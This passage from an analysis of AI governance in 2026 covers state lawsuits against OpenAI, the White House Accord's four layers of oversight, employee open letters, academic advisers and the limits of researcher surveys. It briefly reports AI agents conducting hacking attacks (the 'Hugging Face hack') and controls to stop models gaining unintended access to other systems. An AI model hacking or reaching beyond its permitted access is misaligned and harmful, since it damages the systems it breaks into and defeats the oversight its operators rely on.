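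California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida had already sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

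A court order of either kind would affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. But general laws give developers little notice of which precautions they must take. A judge might rule OpenAI's test environment inadequate without specifying what would have been adequate for another company. A law with clear requirements for testing dangerous models would be fairer to developers and could apply before anyone got hurt.

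### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is another voluntary commitment, like those the White House obtained in 2023. Its name uses the Trump administration's current term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

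The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

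Three of these concern checks on whether safeguards work, whereas the 2023 commitments barely covered how a company should supervise itself. But the four layers don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could keep a damning report private. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one testing method. Six auditors could therefore each apply a different standard.

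President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Its text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. This legal difference matters to some companies. Brockman signed the Accord and promised outside assessment for OpenAI, while the political group he co-founded fights laws that would require safety testing before release. Someone can consistently support a practice and oppose a law requiring it, but voluntary audits cover only the companies that invite them.

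The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competition law could therefore discourage companies from agreeing on strict common rules, especially a joint pause. A government that wanted such rules would have to specify which kinds of cooperation it allows.

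The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force met company representatives and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
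| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The meeting is evidence that the White House hasn't forgotten the Accord, but it doesn't yet show that companies have kept it. Some earlier steps, such as OpenAI's embedded assessments, may count towards it. Anthropic announced its work with Accenture before the Accord existed, so that work can't be a result of the Accord.

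The deadlines at least make the new promises easier to check than most of the 2023 ones. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and who sits on its board committee, though it will take longer to find out whether the auditor can see anything important.

### What employees have signed

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" by its launch in July 2026. Signing an open letter about one's own industry takes more courage than answering an anonymous survey, because employees may worry about promotion or about finding another job in a field with few large employers. The signatures are therefore fairly good evidence that the signatories care about the issue.

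The number of signatories alone doesn't show what most employees think, because someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter. It would also help to know how many signatories worked on frontier models, since these employees can do more to change a company's conduct and are harder to replace.

By the Future of Life Institute's count, only 15 current staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, none of them in the companies' leadership. "Pacing the Frontier" drew about 70 times as many staff signatures nine months later, but concern may not have grown that much. The earlier statement demanded a ban and came from a campaigning organisation, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" was a letter from company staff, and colleagues may have encouraged one another to sign.

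The chief executives Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed an earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI, yet Google and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that American frontier labs slow down together, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Huang disagreed, saying that labs with unsafe experiments should shut down. A statement of concern commits its signatories to very little unless it includes specific actions and dates.

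### Academics as advisers

University researchers influence policy mainly by providing expertise. The clearest example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. He and his colleagues wrote the 2026 edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. Of the 33 other lead writers, chapter leads and writing team members, 14 list a university affiliation, as do 17 of the 24 senior advisers.

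None of those writers lists a frontier AI company as an affiliation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. This separation makes the report more useful to governments than a company's own account of its risks.

The report does not recommend particular policies. That probably makes it easier for experts nominated by more than 30 countries to work together, and for readers who disagree about regulation to accept the same evidence. Contributing to it therefore doesn't show support for any law. An academic who describes the evidence on biological weapons may want governments to restrict models, fund vaccines or wait for better data.

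Academics also advise in less formal ways. In September 2026, scientists from companies and universities published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly speed up the research that improves them. Six of the seven reviewers who graded companies for the latest AI Safety Index work at universities.

This is strong evidence that some prominent academics take public policy seriously. It is much weaker evidence about universities in general, because the same people tend to reappear. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, for example, was a reviewer for the index and a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. To show whether policy work had become a norm, we would need to know whether departments give researchers time for it, count it towards promotion, or expect it of people who aren't already well known.

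### What surveys of researchers can show

Surveys can reach researchers who would not sign an open letter or advise a government. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. Respondents to its previous large survey, in 2023, broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

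The 1,580 respondents were not a random sample of all AI researchers, because researchers chose whether to answer. Those who worry about AI may be more likely to open an email about its future, while others may ignore it because they consider the subject speculative. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, but that figure doesn't account for any such bias, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

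Suppose a group invites 10,000 researchers, 1,580 reply, and 70% of those who reply want more safety research. That is 1,106 people. If everyone who stayed silent disagreed, the true share would be 11%, and if they all agreed, it would be 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation shows how much depends on people who didn't answer. (Only the number of replies comes from the AI Impacts survey.)

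Researchers can reduce non-response bias by offering payment or keeping the subject out of the invitation, and can check for it by comparing respondents with non-respondents by country, seniority and field. These steps can't rule out a difference in attitudes between the two groups, because two equally senior professors in the same department may feel very differently about AI risk.

Surveys of the public have similar problems. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used "representative" inconsistently. The review also criticised surveys for building Western assumptions into their questions. Surveys of researchers can have the same flaw, for instance when they ask about "AI safety" without explaining whether it includes discrimination and privacy.

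A survey from December 2024 is also a poor guide to opinion two years later. It came before the Hugging Face attack, the weakened pause pledges and the rise in safety papers at the leading conferences in 2025 and 2026. Any of these could have changed researchers' minds in either direction.

Even a perfect opinion survey would be weak evidence of what people do. People can say that safety deserves more attention without giving anything up, but acting on that view may mean delaying a paper or refusing to release a model. When NeurIPS stopped requiring impact statements, most authors stopped writing them, though many might still have said in a survey that researchers should consider the consequences of their work.

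Surveys would be more informative if they covered recent conduct. Surveyors could ask researchers whether they had changed a project, held back a model or reported a flaw in the past year because of a safety concern, then check a sample of the answers against the researchers' papers and releases.
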